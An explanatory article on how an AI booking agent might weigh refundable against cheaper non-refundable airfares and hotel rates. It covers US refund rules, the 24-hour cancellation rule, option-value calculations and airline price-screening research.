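# Refundable or cheapest: how an AI agent should value flexibility when it books travel

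## What fare conditions allow, and what "book the cheapest" leaves open

Airlines and hotels commonly sell the same seat or room at two or more prices. The higher price buys the right to cancel and get the money back, sometimes along with other things. Travellers have long made this choice themselves. AI agents, which search, choose and pay on a user's behalf, now make it too, and may have only one short sentence from the user to go on.

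Suppose a user tells an agent to "book the cheapest flight to the conference", and the agent finds a suitable flight with two fares. The non-refundable fare is $300. If the user cancels, the airline keeps the money, though it may give a credit. The refundable fare is $390, and the airline returns it if the user cancels by a deadline. The $90 difference is the flexibility premium, the price of being able to cancel for a refund. An agent that sorts by price and picks the first result buys the $300 seat, but whether that is a good purchase depends on things the user did not mention.

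### What a buyer gets back

Tickets range from refundable to non-refundable. According to the US Department of Transportation's consumer guide *Buying a Ticket*, airlines may create ticket types with any mix of restrictions, and discounted tickets such as basic economy generally have the strictest.

The most restrictive fares allow no change and no refund, so a user who drops the trip loses the whole price. Fares that return a travel credit instead of cash are somewhat better. The credit can go toward a later purchase from the airline, but it usually has an expiry date and is tied to a named traveller. A $300 credit is rarely worth $300 to its holder. Someone who flies with the airline every month will probably spend it, but someone who flew with it once, for a conference, may well let it expire.

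Other fares let the buyer move to a different flight for a change fee, the difference between the old fare and the new one, or both. Some airlines, including Delta, have announced that they were eliminating change fees; Delta did so in August 2020 (US Department of Transportation, 2024). The fare difference can easily be larger than the change fee for someone who changes plans a few days before departure. The most generous fares are fully refundable, and their buyers are entitled to their money back if they do not use the ticket, according to the US Department of Transportation's consumer page *Refunds*.

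An agent therefore learns little from a fare's label. Two "non-refundable" $300 seats can differ by most of $300 in what they leave a user who cancels, so the agent has to read the conditions. Federal regulations help somewhat. The current text of eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, the section that sets minimum standards for how airlines deal with customers, requires an airline to publish its refund and cancellation policies on its website and to disclose any material restrictions on a credit it offers.

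The department tried to go further in 2024 with a rule meant to show buyers change and cancellation fees at the time of purchase. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down because the department had not properly followed the procedure for public notice and comment. In July 2026 the department restored the 2011 disclosure standards, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments* (2026). An agent should not assume that the cancellation fee will appear next to the fare, and may have to check the airline's policy page.

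"Non-refundable" also covers less than many buyers think. It applies when the user withdraws and the flight operates as scheduled. If the airline cancels the flight, the buyer of either seat can decline the alternatives and take a refund. The same holds after a significant change, which for a domestic trip includes a departure three or more hours earlier than planned or an arrival three or more hours later (six hours for an international trip). So the $90 pays almost entirely for protection against problems on the user's side, such as when the organisers move the conference, a child falls ill or an employer withdraws the travel budget.

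The Department of Transportation is working on a refund rule that would change the definition of a flight cancellation, with the stated aim of reducing regulatory burdens, according to Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026). If the new definition is narrower, a refundable fare will protect buyers in some cases that the law no longer covers.

The one exception on the user's side is serious communicable disease. If it affects a consumer's travel in circumstances the regulations define, the airline must, on request, provide a transferable credit that lasts at least five years. Airlines must also make credits valid for five years when they offer them in place of a refund they owe. An ordinary credit, which an airline grants because a user changed their mind, has no such guarantee, so an agent that assumes every credit lasts five years will overvalue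 the cheap fare.

Hotels usually offer a simpler choice. A room might cost $180 if the guest pays now and gives up any refund, or $200 with free cancellation until 6 p.m. two days before arrival. If the guest cancels after the deadline, the hotel typically charges for the first night or the whole stay, depending on its terms. The deadline often falls days before the trip, so a guest who learns on the morning of departure that the meeting is off may have paid for flexibility they can no longer use.

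### The 24-hour rule

US law adds a short period of flexibility to many air fares, including the cheapest. When a buyer makes a reservation at least a week before departure, the airline must, for at least 24 hours, either hold it at the quoted fare without payment or let the buyer cancel without penalty. The rule dates from 2011, when the Department of Transportation required every US or foreign airline with at least one aircraft of 30 or more seats to adopt a customer service plan (Federal Register, *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections*, 2011).

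The provision took effect in January 2012, and its substance has not changed since. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer Service Plan* (2012) matches the text in force in July 2026. The department amended the surrounding section on 2 July 2026, apparently as part of the return to the 2011 disclosure standards, but did not change this paragraph.

The limits of the rule matter more to an agent than its history does:

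- It does not cover a flight that leaves in less than seven days. A user who asks on Monday for a flight on Friday gets only what the fare itself allows.
- The airline chooses between the hold and the refund, and need not offer both. If it takes payment with the reservation, it must refund the full price on a cancellation within 24 hours. The money can take up to seven business days to come back to a credit card.
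- It gives no right to free changes. If the agent picks the wrong date or misspells the user's name, the airline may charge for the correction. Cancelling and booking again may be cheaper, but the fare may have risen in the meantime.
- It does not apply to tickets that the buyer gets through an online travel agency, a travel agent or another third party. These sellers may offer something similar, but the rule does not oblige them to.

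An agent can easily miss the last of these. If an online agency lists the $300 seat at $296, an agent that ranks by price alone will save the user $4 but may give up the right to cancel the next day. The department wrote the exclusion with human and online ticket sellers in mind. On a plain reading, an AI agent that completes the purchase on the airline's own website is buying from the airline, so its user keeps the right. It would be safer to check the airline's terms than to assume this.

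Foreign airlines have to comply too. Cathay Pacific told its partner travel agencies that it applies the rule to bookings made in the US on any route, including those paid for with miles.

For the conference trip, if the agent books the $300 seat from the airline three weeks ahead, the rule gives the user about a day to object. The agent can therefore book first and ask afterwards, though that tactic has its own conditions. The rule doesn't help if the plan changes in the second week.

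### The option inside a refundable fare

In economics, an option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to do a certain thing by a certain date, on terms both sides fixed in advance. Using that right is called exercising the option. Every option has a price (what the holder gives up to get it), a deadline and a payoff (what the holder receives by exercising it).

A refundable fare is a seat and an option sold together. In the conference case the option costs $90. Assume that the fare conditions set the deadline at departure. The payoff is $390 in cash, and the user exercises the option by cancelling. Nobody obliges them to cancel, and if the trip goes ahead they simply let the right lapse. The two seats then cost the user the following:

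| What happens | Non-refundable seat | Refundable seat |
|---|---|---|
| The user travels | $300 | $390 |
| The user cancels before the deadline | $300, less whatever any credit is worth to them | $0 |
| The user drops the trip but misses the deadline | $300 | $390 |

The refundable seat is $90 worse in the first row and up to $300 better in the second. The better choice depends mostly on how likely the second row's outcome is, and a short formula converts that likelihood into a dollar value for the right to a refund. The third row shows that this right is worth something only if somebody remembers to use it.

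Most of the other fare conditions can also be described as options. A fare that returns a credit instead of cash includes an option with a lower payoff. A fare that allows paid changes includes the right to swap one flight for another, but the change fee and the fare difference reduce the value of the swap. The 24-hour rule gives the buyer a free option with a very early deadline. Where the airline offers a hold, the user has an option to buy rather than to cancel, and can buy the seat tomorrow at today's price or decline it.

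Travel insurance, which some airlines sell as an extra, differs from a refundable fare, though the two can look alike. Insurance normally pays only for causes listed in the policy, and the traveller has to make a claim. A refundable fare gives the money back for any reason, including a change of mind.

### What agents can book at present

Agents that can make such purchases reached ordinary consumers in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI unveiled personal agents called Dots, whose advertised tasks included making travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On 13 November it added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a Dot pay with a substitute card number. At first, only US subscribers on the Pro plan could use the wallet. By 2 December, US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan could use it too, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings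 its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026).

A Dot can prepare an order, but the user must still review its contents, cost and payment card, then confirm it by face scan, fingerprint or something equivalent (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases completely, within limits such as a maximum spend, a category of goods or a period of time. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company's statement.

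On 11 November United Airlines announced that it would bar unauthorised personal AI agents from its website and app, and from booking its flights through travel agencies and aggregators. *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) lists the risk of unintended purchases among the reasons. An agent that complies can offer only the cheapest flight among the airlines that allow it access, and it should tell the user so.

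For now, a person normally looks at the booking before payment, but this may not help much with refund conditions. The user asked for the cheapest flight, the total on the screen is $300, and unless the agent has included the cancellation terms in its description of the item, nothing prompts the user to think about cancelling. If OpenAI's plans work out, some users will not see a screen. A spending limit of $400 would not help the agent choose either, since both seats cost less than that.

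"Book the cheapest" can mean the lowest price today, and a user who is certain to travel or close to their card limit may mean that. It can also be a loose way of asking the agent not to waste money. A user still waiting to hear whether the conference has accepted their talk could give the same instruction, and for them the $300 seat may be the wasteful choice. Neither user has said what should happen if plans change, so the agent has to infer that from other information or ask.

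## Calculating what the right to cancel is worth

If a trip will either go ahead as planned or be cancelled, the agent can use one line of algebra to find which of the two fares costs less on average. Many trips can also lose part of their value without becoming worthless, and then the same calculation can lead the agent to choose the wrong fare.

### The break-even probability

Let N be the non-refundable fare and R the refundable one. Let f be any fee the seller keeps when the user cancels the refundable booking, so the refund is R − f. Let s be the salvage value of the non-refundable booking, which is what it is still worth to the user after they cancel it. Let p be the chance that the user cancels before the deadline. A separate section below covers estimating p.

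The non-refundable fare costs N, and with chance p the user recovers s, so its expected cost is N − ps. The refundable fare costs R, and with chance p the user recovers R − f, so its expected cost is R − p(R − f). The refundable fare is cheaper in expectation when

p > (R − N) / (R − f − s)

The break-even probability is the flexibility premium divided by how much more a user who cancels gets back from the refundable booking than from the cheaper one.

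| Choice | What the user recovers from the cheap booking | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $300 or $390 flight, no cancellation fee | nothing | 23% |
| $300 or $390 flight, $50 cancellation fee | nothing | 26% |
| $300 or $390 flight, no cancellation fee | a credit worth $100 | 31% |
| $300 or $390 flight, no cancellation fee | a credit worth $200 | 47% |
| $300 or $390 flight, no cancellation fee | a credit worth the full $300 | 100% |
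| $180 or $200 hotel room, no cancellation fee | nothing | 10% |

The value of the credit makes the largest difference and is the easiest number to get wrong. A reasonable estimate of s is the credit's face value times the chance that the user spends it before it expires. A $300 credit with a two-in-three chance of use is worth about $200. For someone who flies with the airline every month, the chance might be 95%, which makes the credit worth $285 and raises the threshold to 86%. So an agent could correctly buy the refundable seat for an occasional traveller and the cheap one for a frequent flyer, even if both are equally likely to cancel.

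Errors in p lose the user less money near the threshold. With no credit, each percentage point of p adds $3.90 to the value of the right to cancel. A user whose true chance of cancelling is 20% loses $12 on average if the agent buys the refundable seat, and a user whose true chance is 30% loses $27 on average if the agent buys the cheaper one.

### When the trip loses only part of its value

Suppose the user has submitted a talk to the conference. There is a 70% chance that the organisers accept it, and then the trip is worth $800 to the user. There is a 20% chance that they reject it, in which case the user could still go and listen, but the trip would be worth only $150. There is a 10% chance that illness keeps the user at home and the trip is worth nothing.

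The trip's value to the user, V, is the most they would pay to keep it rather than drop it, once they know their circumstances. We don't subtract the fare, because they have already paid it by then. We assume for now that the user learns V before the refund deadline.

Let K be the refund, R − f, which here is $390. A user with a refundable seat cancels when V is below K and gains K − V. When V is above K, they travel and gain nothing from the right to cancel. The payoff is therefore max(K − V, 0), the larger of K − V and zero. In finance, a right with this payoff is called a put option, the right to sell something at a price fixed in advance. Here, the user can "sell" the trip back to the airline for $390.

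The non-refundable seat contains a put option too, though a poorer one, since the user can give up the trip for s. The extra right in the refundable fare is worth the difference between the two:

E[max(K − V, 0)] − E[max(s − V, 0)]

E stands for the expected value, the average over all outcomes weighted by their chances. The agent should buy the refundable fare when this difference is larger than the premium, R − N. If the $300 seat leaves no credit, s is 0 and the second term disappears:

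| What happens | Chance | V | Best action with a refundable seat | Gain from the right | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk accepted | 0.7 | $800 | travel | $0 | $0 |
| Talk rejected | 0.2 | $150 | cancel | $240 | $48 |
| User falls ill | 0.1 | $0 | cancel | $390 | $39 |

The right is worth $87 and costs $90, so the cheap seat is better by $3.

An agent overstates the value of the right to cancel if it multiplies the whole refund by the chance of cancelling, because this ignores the value of the trip the user gives up. With a 30% chance of cancelling, the agent would get 30% of $390, or $117, and wrongly buy the refundable seat because $117 is more than the extra $90 it costs. The break-even formula with p at 30% leads to the same mistake. A user who cancels after their talk is rejected gets $390 back but loses a trip still worth $150 to them, which they would have taken if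 they had bought the $300 seat. The chance of rejection is 20%, so the agent overstates the right by 20% of $150, or $30.

The chance of cancelling depends on the ticket. This user cancels 30% of the time with a refundable seat and 10% of the time with a non-refundable one. Putting 10% into the simple formula gives $39, which is too low. The formula is exact only when the same events would make the user give up either ticket.

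*Pricing Dynamics and Screening Mechanisms* (Scott, 2022) examines nearly 200,000 itineraries that one North American airline sold on a sample of its routes. Passengers cancelled about 12% of them, and cancelled the non-refundable class least often. Some of the difference probably reflects who buys cheap tickets, since people with firm plans have little reason to pay for refunds. Whatever the cause, an agent that learns a cancellation rate from one kind of ticket should be wary of applying it to the other.

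The agent can do this calculation without knowing how good the trip might be. If an accepted talk made the trip worth $8,000 instead of $800, the right would still be worth $87. The agent needs to know only which events could push V below $390, how likely they are, and how far below it they would push V. If cancelling the $300 seat leaves a credit worth $200, the second put option is worth $30 (20% of $50 plus 10% of $200), and the advantage of the refundable seat falls to $57.

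### Deadlines and the arrival of news

A right to cancel helps only if the user learns something before it expires. Suppose the refund deadline falls before any news about the talk or the user's health. At the deadline, the user knows only that the trip is worth $590 on average. That is more than the $390 refund, so they keep the seat, as they would have done without the right to cancel. The right is therefore worth nothing, even though the refundable fare costs $90 more.

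In-between cases are common. Suppose the organisers announce their decisions a month ahead, the refund deadline is a week before departure, and any illness comes in the last few days. The user can cancel in time if their talk is rejected but not if they fall ill, so the right keeps $48 of its value and loses the other $39.

Akan, Ata and Dana (2015), in *Revenue management by sequential screening*, model buyers who learn the value of a purchase at different times. In one example, a buyer has an 80% chance of valuing the ticket at 180 and a 20% chance of valuing it at nothing, and the refund is 100. If the refund is still available when the buyer learns which is true, the ticket is worth 164 to them. If it expires earlier, the ticket is worth 144, the same as one with no refund. Some sellers reduce the refund in steps. When the paper was written, the cruise line Carnival returned 50% of its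 list price for cancellations 30 to 45 days before departure, 25% for 15 to 29 days, and nothing in the last two weeks. With such a schedule, the agent should set K to the refund available on the day the buyer is likely to learn whether they still want the trip, which may be much less than the advertised refund.

The link between learning and the value of keeping a choice open comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates its model, in which a planner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, so the planner has a choice in the second period only if the land was preserved in the first. Between the periods, the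 planner learns what each option is worth. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) gives an example of what a planner might learn. A wild perennial relative of corn was discovered in a Mexican mountain area that was due for development.

The option value in this model is

E[max(…)] − max(E[…])

The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts and then picks the better action. The second is the result for someone who has to choose using only averages. In the conference case, a user with a refundable seat who learns V in time gets a trip or a refund worth $677 on average. One who has to decide beforehand keeps a trip worth $590 on average, so the difference is again $87.

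Fisher shows that this quantity is never negative, because someone who learns more can still do what they would have done anyway. It also does not depend on the decision-maker disliking risk. It is zero if no information arrives before the deadline, so an early refund deadline can make the right worthless.

### Moving the trip instead of dropping it

Trips are often rescheduled rather than cancelled. Suppose the conference moves by a week and the user still wants to go. If the non-refundable fare allows changes, the user can put the $300 toward the new flight. The credit is then worth its full face value less any change fee, because the user is taking that flight anyway.

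The holder of a refundable seat gets $390 back and uses it to buy the new flight. Both users pay the new flight's price, so a rise in fares hurts them equally. If there is no change fee, the refundable seat's holder is $90 better off at this point, but this only recovers the premium they paid at the start. Their only overall gain is that they can now buy from any airline.

The agent should therefore estimate separately the chance that the user drops the trip and the chance that they move it. Suppose these are 10% and 20%, and a credit from a dropped trip would be worth $100 to this user. For simplicity, assume the dropped trip itself is worth nothing. The right to a refund is then worth 10% of $290 plus 20% of $90, or $47. With a $75 change fee, it is worth $62. If the cheap fare allows no changes and leaves no credit, the user loses $300 in either event, and the right is worth $117, more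 than its price. An agent that uses a single "30% chance that plans change" can't distinguish these cases.

### Waiting to book

The agent's third choice is to buy nothing yet. A user who waits until they know V, the value of the trip, buys only if V is more than the fare on that day.

Suppose the talk decision and all other news will arrive within a week, and the agent expects the cheap fare to be $350 by then. If the user waits, they will buy only in the 70% of cases where the trip is worth $800, so their average gain is 70% of $450, or $315. Buying the $300 seat today gives an average gain of $290 (the trip's average value of $590 minus the fare), and buying the refundable seat gives $287. Waiting is best as long as the later fare is below about $386.

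According to *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013), acting now is right only if the gain from it is larger than the sum of two amounts. The first is what the user would gain from being able to act later even if they learned nothing in the meantime, and the second is what learning adds. Here the first is $240, because the user could buy a trip worth $590 for $350. Learning adds $75, because they can skip the purchase in the bad cases. The sum is $315, which is more than the $290 gain from acting now, so acting now is not right under this rule.

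Small changes can erase the advantage of waiting, though. A one-in-ten chance that the flight sells out reduces the gain from waiting from $315 to about $284, which makes buying today better. Buying today is also better if the user will know about the talk in a week but could still fall ill later, because the gain from waiting is then $280. Scott notes that airlines raise and lower fares and sometimes withdraw a ticket type, so a buyer who delays may have worse options.

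Some airlines let buyers hold a fare for a fee. *Pricing the Flexibility of Air Tickets* (Kulkarni, 2017) describes FareLock, which the Indian carrier Jet Airways offered for 350 rupees on domestic flights and 700 on international ones. It let the buyer book later at the fare quoted when they paid the fee. This is a call option, the right to buy something at a price fixed in advance. A similar hold on the $300 seat would be worth up to $60 to the conference user if all the news arrived before the hold expired. Where an airline offers a free 24-hour hold, the agent should take it whenever a day is long enough to learn something.

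A fully refundable seat can be seen the same way. The user gets the $390 back if they cancel, so in effect they hold a free right to travel for $390. *Revenue Management with Partially Refundable Fares* develops a similar comparison for tickets that return only part of the price. If the refundable seat had a $50 cancellation fee, buying it would be like paying $50 now for the right to travel for another $340. These sums leave out what the holder may gain by rebooking if fares fall, which a later section covers.

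### Where the comparison with traded options fails

The refund is a put option, and traders have methods for pricing options. The best known, the Black–Scholes model, calculates an option's price from the current price of a share, how much that price fluctuates, the time left and the interest rate. Researchers have applied it to air travel, but to a different risk.

Jain and Cox (2011), in *Airfare price insurance*, collected prices for 14 airfares on 79 consecutive days and used the model to value contracts that would protect a traveller against fare movements. The values ranged from 1.55% to 11.28% of the average ticket price, or roughly $5 to $34 on a $300 fare. Kulkarni tested the FareLock fee in a similar way, with two months of prices on four routes. Both measure how much fares fluctuate, but not how likely the traveller's plans are to change. If a fare stayed at $300 for a month, a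 model based only on fares would put almost no value on the right to cancel, even if the organisers rejected the user's talk during that month.

Even for fares, a buyer can't easily copy the method, because Jain and Cox worked from price records that a customer would not have at the time of purchase. They expected airlines to be able to estimate the fluctuations better than customers could, and to price the contracts at a profit.

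The Black–Scholes argument also relies on being able to trade the share freely. Anyone who can do that can reproduce the option's payoff, so the option has to cost the same as reproducing it, whoever holds it. Nobody can buy and sell this user's trip, and the ticket generally carries the user's name. The $87 is what the right is worth to one person with one set of plans, and a colleague on the same flight might value it at $5 or $200. The argument also depends on prices moving continuously, whereas news about a trip tends to arrive all at once, for example in an email from the organisers.

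The shape of the payoff does carry over. It implies that, for a given average V, a wider spread of possible outcomes generally makes the right to cancel more valuable, because the user can cancel the booking if things turn out badly and keep it otherwise.

### Risk aversion

The calculations so far treat a dollar as equally useful in every outcome. Most people are somewhat risk averse, and would give up a little money on average to avoid a bad result. Risk aversion can favour the non-refundable seat as well as the refundable one.

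Suppose a user has $1,000 to last until payday, and their well-being rises with the logarithm of their money, a standard assumption under which every halving hurts equally. Suppose first that V arrives as cash, because the user is going to the conference to earn fees. With the $300 seat, they could pay the fare and earn nothing. Allowing for risk, the refundable seat is worth about $31 more to them than the cheap one, although it is $3 worse on average.

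If the trip is a holiday that the user will either take or cancel, it brings them pleasure but no money. The non-refundable seat costs $300 either way. The refundable seat costs nothing if they cancel but $390 if they travel, which leaves them with less money than any other outcome. The non-refundable seat is therefore the safe one for their bank balance, and the break-even probability of cancelling rises from 23% to 28%.

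Economists argued over much the same question about parks. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, introduced the idea behind option value. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, recount the example of a privately owned park with a unique resource, such as Sequoia. People who might visit one day would pay something to keep it open, even if they never go. The owner has no way to charge them, so may close a park that is worth keeping. Weisbrod considered this value significant when people bought the good rarely and weren't sure they would buy it at all, and when restarting production was very expensive.

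Weisbrod treated this as a benefit on top of what visitors gain from visiting. Another economist, Long, replied in 1967 that option value was just consumer's surplus, the ordinary gain to users, under a new name and should not be counted twice. Reiling and Anderson side mostly with Weisbrod, because Long's account leaves out the uncertainty about whether people will want the good. But Long's warning applies to a booking agent. The $87 already includes everything the user expects to gain from being free to cancel, so an agent that adds a bonus for flexibility counts part of that gain twice.

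Later writers defined option value more narrowly, as the amount by which a person's willingness to pay for the option differs from their expected gain. In 1972 Krutilla and colleagues concluded that it could never be negative, while Schmalensee concluded that it could be positive or negative. Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, traced the disagreement to two assumptions behind the first result: that people have the same income in every outcome, and that they are equally well off in every outcome if the good is available at the preferred price. Under these assumptions an extra dollar is equally useful in every outcome, which is often untrue for travellers. Someone who cancels because they lost their job needs the $390 much more than someone who cancels because better-paid work came up.

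For most fares, the agent can probably ignore risk aversion. If the user travelling to earn fees had $20,000 instead of $1,000, risk aversion would add less than $2 to the value of the refundable seat. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, similarly reports that using expected gains alone seems to cause no major errors. But when a booking is large relative to the user's money, the agent should consider how short of money the user would be in each outcome.

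### Users who can't say what might go wrong

All of this requires a list of outcomes with a chance for each, which many users couldn't supply. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) starts from choices instead. A person chooses a menu now and will pick one item from it later. They have a preference for flexibility if they always find a menu at least as good as any smaller menu made from part of it. They may also strictly prefer a menu with two items to either item alone. A refundable seat offers the menu "travel, or take $390", and a user may well prefer that to committing to either one.

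Kreps proved that someone who chooses like this behaves as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The value of a menu A can be written as

Σ max u(x, t)

where the sum runs over the possible future tastes t, and for each taste the person picks the item x in A with the highest u. This is close to the formula for the refund, since in both the person picks the best available item once they know the outcome. Here, though, the tastes are inferred from the person's choices, and nobody has to list them in advance. So a user who says "I'd just like to be able to change my mind" is being perfectly coherent, and the agent has no grounds to reject the request because no reason came with it.

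Working backwards from what users bought is harder. In Kreps's model, more than one set of possible tastes can explain the same choices. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) could identify a single set only by using a richer range of choices than Kreps had. An agent can therefore infer from a few past refundable bookings that the user valued flexibility on those trips, but not how likely the user thought they were to cancel.

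Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who sometimes prefer commitment. A user who has twice backed out of visiting their parents may want a ticket that would be painful to waste. For this user, the right to cancel may by itself have a negative value, which the formulas above never produce. An agent would normally learn this only if the user mentioned it.

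## What sellers charge for flexibility, and why

The right to cancel was worth $87 to the conference user, and the airline charged $90 for it. Those numbers are close only because of how the example is set up. The airline doesn't know this user's plans, and it charges the same premium whether a traveler is 1% or 60% likely to cancel.

In insurance terms, the premium is fair if it just covers what the airline expects to lose by promising refunds. Suppose a refundable seat sells for $390, a non-refundable one sells for $300, and 30% of refundable buyers cancel. If the airline can't resell the cancelled seats, it keeps an average of $273 per refundable booking, which is $27 less than it gets for a non-refundable one. If it resells each of them for $300, it keeps $363, or $63 more. So the $90 premium can be lower or higher than the airline's expected loss, depending on how full the flight is.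 Airlines also use refund terms to charge some buyers more than others, so costs explain only part of the premium.

### How a menu of refund terms separates buyers

An airline would like to charge business travellers more than holidaymakers, but it can't tell them apart, and business travellers would claim to be on holiday if asked. Instead, it can offer two tickets that appeal to different groups, which economists call screening. In sequential screening, buyers pick a ticket while they are still unsure of their plans. Once they know, they either travel or take whatever refund the ticket allows. Courty and Li worked out in *Sequential Screening* (2000) which menu of tickets earns the seller most.

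Courty and Li's 1998 working paper of the same title opens with an example. Half of the potential passengers are leisure travellers, who value the trip at $600 for certain. The other half are business travellers, who have a 50% chance of needing the trip. It is worth $1,000 to them if they need it and nothing otherwise. Carrying one more passenger costs the airline very little.

Suppose first that the airline waits until everyone knows their plans and then sells at one price. Its best price is $600. All the leisure travellers and the business travellers who turn out to need the trip buy at that price, so the airline earns $450 per potential passenger.

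Now suppose it sells early and offers a $600 ticket with no refund and a $1,000 ticket with a full refund. Leisure travellers take the $600 ticket. For a business traveller, that ticket buys a 50% chance of a $1,000 trip, which is a loss of $100 on average. The refundable ticket costs them $1,000 if they travel and nothing if they don't, so they prefer it. The airline now earns $550 per potential passenger, 22% more than before. (Courty and Li put the increase at one-third, apparently because their average leaves out the refunds.)

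This $400 premium is the difference between what the two groups would pay for a trip, and the cost of refunds plays no part in setting it. If the trip were worth $900 to business travellers, the premium would fall to $300, even though they would be just as likely to cancel.

Once business travellers are sure enough of their plans to consider the cheap ticket, their chance of cancelling, h, affects how much the airline can charge for the refundable one. If they are indifferent to risk, the most it can charge without losing them to the cheap ticket is N / (1 − h), where N is the cheap ticket's price, and never more than the $1,000 the trip is worth.

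| Business traveller's chance of cancelling | Highest refundable price | Premium over the $600 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 | $400 |
| 30% | $857 | $257 |
| 10% | $667 | $67 |
| 0% | $600 | $0 |

In the second and third rows, the break-even probability from the previous section equals the business traveller's chance of cancelling. The premium therefore reflects the plans of the airline's intended buyers, so an agent shouldn't treat a high premium as a sign that its own user is likely to cancel. If the user is less likely to cancel than those buyers, the cheap fare is usually the better buy.

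The theory also explains why cheap tickets are inflexible even when a refund would cost the airline almost nothing. Leisure travellers lose little by giving up a refund they are unlikely to need, but the missing refund puts off business travellers, who would otherwise buy the cheap ticket too. For business travellers, the best refund in Courty and Li's model equals the seller's cost of providing the seat, which is higher when another passenger wants it. *Selling Tickets as Options*, a 2015 working paper that adds limited capacity to the model, accordingly finds that an airline does best by selling high-value customers fully refundable fares when seats are scarce and partially refundable ones when seats are plentiful.

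Sellers may have other reasons to offer both kinds of ticket. *Robust Pricing with Refunds* (Hinnosaar and Kawai, 2018) studies a seller who doesn't know how much buyers already know about whether the product will suit them. The seller's safest policy mixes a generous refund with random non-refundable discounts. If airlines do something similar, a temporary sale on the non-refundable fare widens the premium for a refundable one, even though travelers are as likely to cancel as before.

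### Evidence from US air fares

Escobari and Jindapon (2014), in *Price Discrimination through Refund Contracts in Airlines*, tested a version of this theory on 96 US flights that left on Thursday 22 June 2006, all on routes where only one airline flew non-stop. They recorded the lowest refundable and non-refundable one-way economy fares on Expedia every three days from 82 days before departure to the day before. Both fares were for the same seat at the same moment, so subtracting one from the other removes most differences in cost between flights and dates.

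The refundable fare averaged $494 and the non-refundable one $328, a premium of 51%. At those prices, a traveller who would get nothing back from the non-refundable ticket breaks even on the refundable one if the chance of cancelling is 34%. Few travellers cancel that often. In Scott's data from another airline in 2019, cancellation rates ranged from about 5% to 14% across flight segments.

Escobari and Jindapon split the gap between refundable and non-refundable fares into two parts. The first is the refund's value to a leisure traveller, measured by the extra they would pay for a refundable ticket. The second is price discrimination, the amount by which the refundable fare exceeds the most that leisure traveller would pay for a refundable ticket. In one of their examples, a somewhat risk-averse leisure traveller values the trip at $500 and has a 60% chance of taking it, so they would pay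 up to $500 for a refundable ticket and up to $268 for a non-refundable one. A business traveller values the trip at $800 and has a 30% chance of taking it. The airline charges $268 for the non-refundable ticket and $800 for the refundable one. Of the $532 gap, $232 is refund value and $300 is price discrimination.

The split can't be applied directly to the real fares, because nobody observes the most that leisure travellers would have paid. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the average $167 gap was price discrimination.

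In Escobari and Jindapon's data, the gap between refundable and non-refundable fares stayed roughly level until two or three weeks before departure and then shrank quickly. They describe the gap as 298% larger at 16 days than at one day, but their regression uses logarithms, and converting the coefficient gives a gap about 20 times as large at 16 days and 8 times as large at seven. At four days, the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from the gap at one day. It shrank mainly because the non-refundable fare rose faster than the refundable one, so a user who waits for a smaller premium may pay more for either ticket.

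Escobari and Jindapon conclude that airlines lose the ability to separate buyers as travelers' plans become firm. That fits the shrinking premium for refundable fares, but a fair price for flexibility would also shrink, since less can go wrong in four days than in forty. Airlines also withdraw advance-purchase discounts as departure approaches, which would narrow the gap by raising the cheap fare.

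Sturm and Winters (2009), in *Does Time Have Value?*, tested the fair-price explanation more directly by applying option pricing theory to refundable fares. The right to a refund works like a put option, which should normally cost more when it has more time to run. In three and a half months of daily prices from Delta and Southwest, they found little evidence that the airlines charged for this extra time. The right to a refund did appear to cost more on routes dominated by business travel than on holiday routes. This could partly reflect cost, since business travellers may cancel more often, but screening would produce the same pattern. Someone flying to a business city for a holiday may therefore get a particularly poor deal on flexibility.

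The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem. In Escobari and Jindapon's data, the gap between refundable and nonrefundable fares barely changed over most of the 82 days, which is hard to explain if the price of flexibility falls steadily as departure approaches.

Travelers who pay the premium for a refundable ticket today often get more than the right to a refund. Scott reports that seven of the nine largest North American airlines sell economy tickets in classes that combine better quality with lower cancellation fees. The agent should subtract from the premium the value of any extras the user would have bought anyway. If the $390 conference seat includes a bag for which the user would otherwise pay $35 at booking, the right to cancel costs $55, which is a good price for a right worth $87.

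### When buyer and seller both gain

A refund can benefit both the traveller and the airline. Suppose the conference flight is full, and a late customer would pay $250 for a seat. With a non-refundable ticket, the user flies even if the organisers reject their talk, though the trip is then worth only $150 to them. If they fall ill, they have no reason to tell the airline, and the seat may go empty. If the airline instead promises a $250 refund, the user gives up the seat in both cases, and the airline resells it for the same amount. The promise is worth $45 to the user on average and costs the airline nothing, so any extra charge below $45 leaves both better off.

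If the flight has empty seats anyway, a cancellation doesn't let the airline sell another ticket. Every dollar of refund then costs the airline a dollar, and a user who cancels also loses whatever the trip was still worth to them. If the user isn't risk averse and would have bought the cheap ticket anyway, the airline can't set an extra charge for refundability that benefits both sides. A refundable ticket can still benefit both if it attracts a new customer, like the business traveller who would never buy the $600 ticket.

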